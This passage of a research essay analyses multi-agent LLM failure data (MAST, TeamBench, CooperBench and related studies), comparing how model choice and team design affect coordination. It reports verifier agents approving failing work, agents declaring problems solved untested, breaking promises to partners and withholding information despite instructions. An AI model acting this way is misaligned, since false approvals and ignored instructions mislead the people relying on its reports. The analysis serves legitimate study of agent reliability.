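| All labels | 801 | 293 | −63% | 580 | 213 | −63% |

Switching to the better model removes 63% of the labels in either team, while moving from ChatDev to MetaGPT removes only about 27% with either model. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model matters more than twice as much as the design.

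That ratio depends on which models and teams the researchers compared. CodeLlama is a very weak baseline, with seven or eight different failures in a typical ChatDev run and almost six in a MetaGPT run, so a builder who replaces a good model with a slightly better one shouldn't expect a 63% reduction. ChatDev and MetaGPT both imitate software companies, and less similar teams might differ by much more than 27%.

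The changes behind the matching totals were also very different. In MetaGPT, the better model removed most of the design failures and hardly any of the verification failures. In ChatDev, it did nearly the opposite.

Repeated steps are the clearest case. ChatDev repeated steps in 97 of 100 runs with CodeLlama and 96 with Qwen, and it failed to recognise when to stop in 97 and 94 runs respectively. In MetaGPT, switching from CodeLlama to Qwen cut repeated steps from 99 runs to 35 and failures to recognise when to stop from 76 to three. Qwen can evidently write a program without repeating steps, but it rarely did so in ChatDev. This is some of the best evidence in the MAST data for the design explanation. A plausible cause is ChatDev's way of working, in which two agents talk until one of them writes a closing phrase.

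The way runs are marked could also explain this result. A run gets one mark for repetition whether it repeats one step or fifty, so Qwen may have repeated itself far less than CodeLlama in ChatDev without changing the count. The marks also don't measure how much harm the repetition did.

One failure, stopping too early, became more common with the better model. It occurred in 26 of MetaGPT's runs with CodeLlama and 47 with Qwen, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Perhaps a team that can't stop has few opportunities to stop too early, so fixing the first fault made the second more common. However, at least two CodeLlama runs had both faults, since the two add up to 102 labels in 100 runs.

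All these figures come from the judge model, which may label short, orderly traces more accurately than long, chaotic ones. No one checked whether the 400 programs worked, so the labels don't show how much the better model raised the success rate.

### How CodeLlama tilts the MAST percentages

By a rough estimate, CodeLlama, an old model, supplied about 28% of the labels behind MAST's published percentages from 12% of the runs. Its 200 runs carry 1,381 labels, and CodeLlama and the other open model together have 1,887. Labels for the 1,242 runs on other models can be estimated from a dataset page, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, which gives the proportion of possible labels that the judge marked for each combination of system and model. Those proportions imply about 3,060 labels, which brings the total to about 4,950. The estimate is rough partly because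 the page lists identical rates for several different systems, which suggests an error.

Removing CodeLlama would barely change the three categories' shares of the labels. System design would go from 44% to about 43%, inter-agent misalignment from 32% to 33%, and verification from 23.5% to 24%.

The rare modes, by contrast, were mainly a problem of weak models, at least in these teams. Role violations make up 1.5% of all labels, or about 74, and 57 of those come from CodeLlama. Ignored input makes up 1.9%, or about 94, with 82 from CodeLlama and practically all the rest from Qwen. If the estimate of 94 is close, the judge hardly ever marked an agent on GPT-4o or Claude as ignoring a colleague.

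### A newer model with more design failures

A newer model doesn't guarantee fewer failures. Cemri and colleagues also ran MetaGPT 100 times with GPT-4o and 100 times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months later. The GPT-4o runs had 39% fewer system-design failures and also fewer failures between agents. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may be better at following instructions or at the "social reasoning" that the team requires. MetaGPT's prompts may also suit GPT-4o better, in which case rewriting them for Claude could narrow the gap.

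MetaGPT had frequent verification failures with both models, and only marginally fewer with GPT-4o. It also checked its work badly with CodeLlama and Qwen. ChatDev's verification failures, however, fell by 82% when Qwen replaced CodeLlama. A better model probably improves checking more when the team's process includes a proper opportunity to check, as ChatDev's does in its review and testing phases.

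### What shrank in newer models, and what didn't

None of these four models is recent. In February 2026, researchers from IBM and Berkeley applied MAST to newer ones in an article published by Hugging Face. They labelled 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent searches a simulated computer system's alerts, logs and measurements to find out why the system broke down. They changed only the model and kept the agent the same, so the comparison is better controlled than most. But they tested a single agent, so the results only cover failures that can happen without a partner.

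| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average share of the true causes found | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Different failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Lost history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 31% | 92% | 94% |
| Incorrect check, in failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |

The bottom row repeats figures from *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, which seem to describe the same runs.

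Gemini never lost its history, and it contradicted its own reasoning a third as often as the weakest model did. Incorrect checks fell much less, from 94% of failed runs to 66%. Gemini often identified the right signals and then declared the problem solved without testing its conclusion. An incorrect check was also a stronger warning sign with Gemini. Such checks were nearly five times as common in its failed runs as in its successful ones, compared with about twice as common for the other two models.

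The article is inconsistent about how serious incorrect checking is, first calling it the strongest predictor of failure and later listing it among the failures an agent can recover from. Both descriptions have some merit, since half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained an incorrect check.

Repeated steps seem to persist across models because repetition can be useful. They appeared in more than 90% of Kimi's successful runs. After restarting a server, a sensible agent, like a human engineer, checks the same measurement several times to see whether the server is recovering. Gemini repeated itself less in failed runs than in successful ones, perhaps because it sometimes stopped checking too soon. If this label disappears with the next model, that model may be worse at the job.

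### Checkers in an actual team

Checking is also a weak point when a separate agent does it. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. A planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the code. An executor edits and runs the code but sees only a brief. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence and decides whether to approve the work. The operating system enforces these limits, so an agent can't take over another's job.

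In one experiment, the researchers put three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI into the roles of planner, executor and verifier in all 27 combinations and ran each combination on 25 tasks. Each model therefore checked the work of the same nine pairs of planner and executor, which makes the comparison between verifiers fairly even.

The verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests. The rate was 77% for Gemini 3 Flash, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Haiku tended to approve work without looking at the evidence, and Gemini tended to repeat the executor's claim that everything was finished. The verifiers made the opposite mistake much less often, and each rejected less than 19% of the good submissions.

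The 49% figure excludes runs in which the verifier never gave a verdict. When Kim and colleagues included those runs, the rate fell to 22%. Their verifiers were still poor enough to do harm. In a separate test on 155 tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

Gemini 3 Flash was thus weak at checking in both studies, once when it judged its own work and once when it judged another agent's. The choice of model matters, since results ranged from 36% to 77%, but these are small models, so we can't tell from this study how well the strongest current ones would do as verifiers. It is not encouraging that Shekkizhar and colleagues, who used much stronger models from 2026, found no run in which an agent tested another's claim at its source.

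### Two programmers in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether two agents that can each program well can program together. Each agent must add one feature to the same existing software. For example, one has to make images editable while the other adds a backup function to the same part of the program. The features are compatible, but in 77% of the 652 tasks, even the reference solutions make conflicting changes to the same code.

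Each agent works on its own copy of the code, sees only its own assignment and can message the other at any time. Software then merges the two sets of changes. A small model resolves trivial conflicts, such as different indentation, so that these don't count as failures of cooperation. The pair succeeds only if the merge works and both features pass their tests. For comparison, one agent also does both assignments alone.

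With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent. The drop was smaller for two small Qwen models, but their single-agent success rates were so low that they had little room to fall. Among the five models tested, the stronger ones didn't have a smaller gap between single agents and pairs.

The pairs spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages and succeeded no more often than pairs that couldn't communicate. The messages did help the agents avoid conflicting changes. When an agent opened with a plan, the changes conflicted in 29% of runs, compared with 52% otherwise. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one run, the agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code needed to share.

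Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find out why cooperation broke down:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it hadn't.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange what they needed, for example because one never answered a direct question.

With only 50 runs, the order of the three causes is uncertain, but the most common one closely resembles MAST's "ignored input", the label that almost disappeared once the MAST teams ran on better models than CodeLlama and Qwen. The two studies used different definitions and annotators, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that a failure can disappear in a team that takes turns and return when capable agents work at the same time on separate copies.

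Adding agents lowered the success rate on 46 tasks from an easier part of the collection, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds a feature that can fail. If features are equally reliable and fail independently, a 68.6% chance that two both work means each works about 83% of the time. Three would then all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The measured rates are well below these figures, so the larger groups probably had more trouble coordinating.

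A later version of the paper, for a conference in October 2026, has two results that help separate the explanations of failure. One is that the best models still failed about half the time on pairs of features that each agent could build alone. Khatua and colleagues conclude that programming difficulty can't be the only reason. It may be part of the reason, because an agent that has built a feature once may not manage it again. If each agent repeats its success 85% of the time, even perfectly coordinated pairs will fail 28% of the time, which would leave roughly 20 percentage points of the failure rate unexplained.

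The researchers also gave the tasks to pairs of human developers under the same restrictions. The developers solved nine in ten, while the agents solved three in ten. Dividing the tasks therefore doesn't make them impossible, and the researchers infer that it isn't the root cause of the agents' failures. That inference is reasonable, but someone building with today's agents still does better by giving both features to one agent.

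GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and stronger models have replaced them. The study gives good reason to doubt that a model that is good at programming will also be good at cooperating, but its 25% figure doesn't describe current agents.

### Whether better models lose less by working together

*CooperBench* compares too few models to show a trend. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compares how eleven models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, perform alone and together. The weakest models lost about half their solo success when they had to collaborate. The loss shrank steadily as the models became more capable, but even the best lost something. All eleven lost most on tasks that required spatial coordination and least on constraint problems, where the agents must find a solution that satisfies a set of conditions.

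This result supports the model explanation more than *CooperBench* does. The studies differ most obviously in their tasks, so better models may be able to coordinate on a puzzle well before they can merge two half-finished changes to a large program.

In *TeamBench*, the effect of using a team depended on the model. Kim and colleagues compared a team of planner, executor and verifier with a single agent on 90 tasks, using 13 models. The team outperformed the single agent by 20 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16 with GPT-5.4. With Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the test, the team solved 37.8% and the single agent 35.6%, a difference of two tasks. The weakest models, including the Qwen 3 family, did worse as a team than alone, mainly because they made errors in their tool commands or ran out of room for the conversation.

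So a team seems to need models good enough to keep it running, and it adds little once a model can do the task alone. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern across tasks. The team scored 15.7 points higher than a single agent on the 20% of tasks that were hardest for the single agent, and 7 to 10 points lower on the easiest 60%.

Part of this pattern may be an artifact of sorting tasks by the single agent's score. Suppose a team and a single agent each try every task once, with a 50% chance of solving it. On average, the team will be 50 points ahead on the tasks the single agent failed and 50 points behind on those it solved. Subtracting the same score used to sort the tasks therefore makes the team look better on "hard" tasks even when it is no better overall. In *TeamBench*, the team's average advantage across all 155 of these tasks was half a point, with gains at one end and losses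 at the other, as such an artifact would produce. Luck is a less likely explanation for a 20-point gain on 90 tasks.

Yang and Shi designed their customer-service experiment to avoid this problem by measuring each model's capability on different companies from the one where they compared it with the team. They estimate that a model scoring ten points higher gains about four points less from a team. But the true figure could be anything from 15 points less to 7 points more, so the experiment doesn't settle whether better models benefit less.

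Their results do show that a better model can make a team worse. At the phone company, replacing GPT-5-nano with Gemini 3 Flash almost tripled the single agent's success rate but nearly halved the team's. Some of the team's decline came from the token limit, which it reached far more often with the stronger model.

### Knowing what a partner needs

*ToMAS* comes closest to testing, on MAST's own traces, whether stronger models are better at judging what another agent knows. In MetaGPT, the share of failures that Ishfaq and Melo could turn into a clear question about a partner's knowledge varied enormously with the model:

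| Model in MetaGPT | Traces examined | Turned into a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 28 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47 | 4 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 86 | 0 | 0% |

CodeLlama's zero makes sense because an agent can misjudge what its partner knows only if the partner knows something definite, and in many of the CodeLlama runs, no agent did. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude is too large to attribute to capability. It may reflect how the two models write their messages, or how the annotators read them. Ishfaq and Melo tested their agreement on only 18 traces (kappa 0.92), and eight of those were AG2 runs that the rules excluded almost automatically.

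Not all the questions clearly concern what a partner knows. In one, a coder writes a daily schedule in the wrong format and a tester runs it without checking. A tester who knew the right format would have caught the mistake without knowing what the coder believed.

Ishfaq and Melo then tried to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 39 questions. The training changed the model so little that its answers stayed the same, and every version passed the same two of 28 test questions. Ishfaq and Melo do not claim that the training had an effect. Their experiment leaves open whether practice would help and whether a frontier model would do better on the same questions.

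They also cite evidence that a model may pass a written test of theory of mind and be no better as a teammate. In studies of coordination games, models answered more than 80% of questions about the situation correctly, but fewer than 40% of questions about what a partner knew. In another study, frontier models could report a partner's beliefs but scored zero on hard tasks that required them to act on those beliefs.

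A hidden-profile task can separate these abilities from skill at the job. Suppose three agents have to choose between two suppliers. All three know the same two good things about supplier A, and each knows one good thing about supplier B that the others don't. If they pool what they know, B wins by three points to two, but if they discuss only what they have in common, they choose A. Comparing the totals is easy, so a group that chooses A has either failed to share its facts or failed to use them. A researcher can confirm that the comparison is easy enough by giving all the facts to one agent.

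Ishfaq and Melo cite a related study in which agents exchanged messages successfully but failed to combine the information in them. *TeamBench* reports a similar problem. Only the planner could pass on the full requirements, and its messages included 79% of the critical details on average, but only 24% of those details appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The real loss is smaller, because an executor can act on a detail without repeating its wording. Still, the planner's failure to mention details clearly wasn't the main obstacle. Silence wasn't the most common problem in *CooperBench* either. Agents there often announced their plans, but their partners didn't take them into account.

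Agents sometimes withhold information even when they understand the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents were instructed to maximise the group's revenue, and sharing information had no downside for the sender. Several widely used models still withheld it, though they performed almost perfectly when software shared the information for them. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

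The remedies differed too. Models that lacked the skill improved when they received an explicit procedure, and models that had the skill but didn't share improved when the sender earned a small bonus for sharing. So an agent that stays silent may understand what its partner needs but have no reason to send it beyond an instruction, which it doesn't follow.

### Failures that need a capable agent

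Some failures happen only when agents are fairly capable. An agent has to plan precisely before it can make and break a promise about lines 100 to 104 of a program, and CodeLlama's runs usually collapsed long before that point. Yan's complaint that Devin's managers wrongly assumed their subordinates shared their knowledge likewise concerns agents capable of managing other agents.

Builders also give better models harder tasks. In AG2, the judge assigned 2.2 failure labels per run on school mathematics and 3.1 on olympiad problems. Cemri and colleagues say both sets of runs used GPT-4o, but their list of runs shows GPT-4 for the school exercises, so the model may explain part of the difference. If a builder switches to a better model and a harder task at the same time, the number of failures may not fall.

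A more reliable model can fail as often as a weaker one if it is given longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes will finish that task 90% of the time, but it will finish a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. Real agents do recover from many mistakes, so their success rate usually falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

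*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, finds roughly this division. Agents have become much better at choosing a single tool, at short web tasks and at narrow programming jobs, but their failures multiply as tasks get longer. In one of the reviewed studies, agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks succeeded on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops, even though the information they needed was still available. Only two of the 27 papers focus on teams, and some of the figures are already out of date, so the review is better evidence for the pattern than for its current size.

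Agents that work longer can also investigate too much. *ITBench-AA*, which tests newer models on incidents like those in ITBench, reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that kept investigating tended to blame symptoms that occurred at the same time as the fault, or the mechanism the benchmark had used to cause it. These scores aren't comparable with the 75.5% for Gemini 3 Flash in the earlier study, which measured something else, and they come without MAST labels.

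None of these studies reran ChatDev, MetaGPT or any other MAST team on a 2026 frontier model and labelled the new traces with the original definitions and judge. Without that comparison, nobody can say which of the 14 failure modes would disappear if those teams used a current model. The evidence comes instead from a single agent on ITBench, pairs of programmers, and teams that researchers built for other purposes.

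*COOP²* (2026) shows what a suitable experiment could look like. It combines three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 4 Scout) with three ways of organising the agents, two team sizes and two simulated environments, and repeats each of the 36 combinations five times. The agents either work independently, follow a leader's directions, or discuss their plans in turn. Because every model is tested in every arrangement, the results can show whether a better model helps all teams equally or only some. This is worth checking because the CodeLlama and Qwen teams had identical 63% reductions but improved in almost opposite ways.
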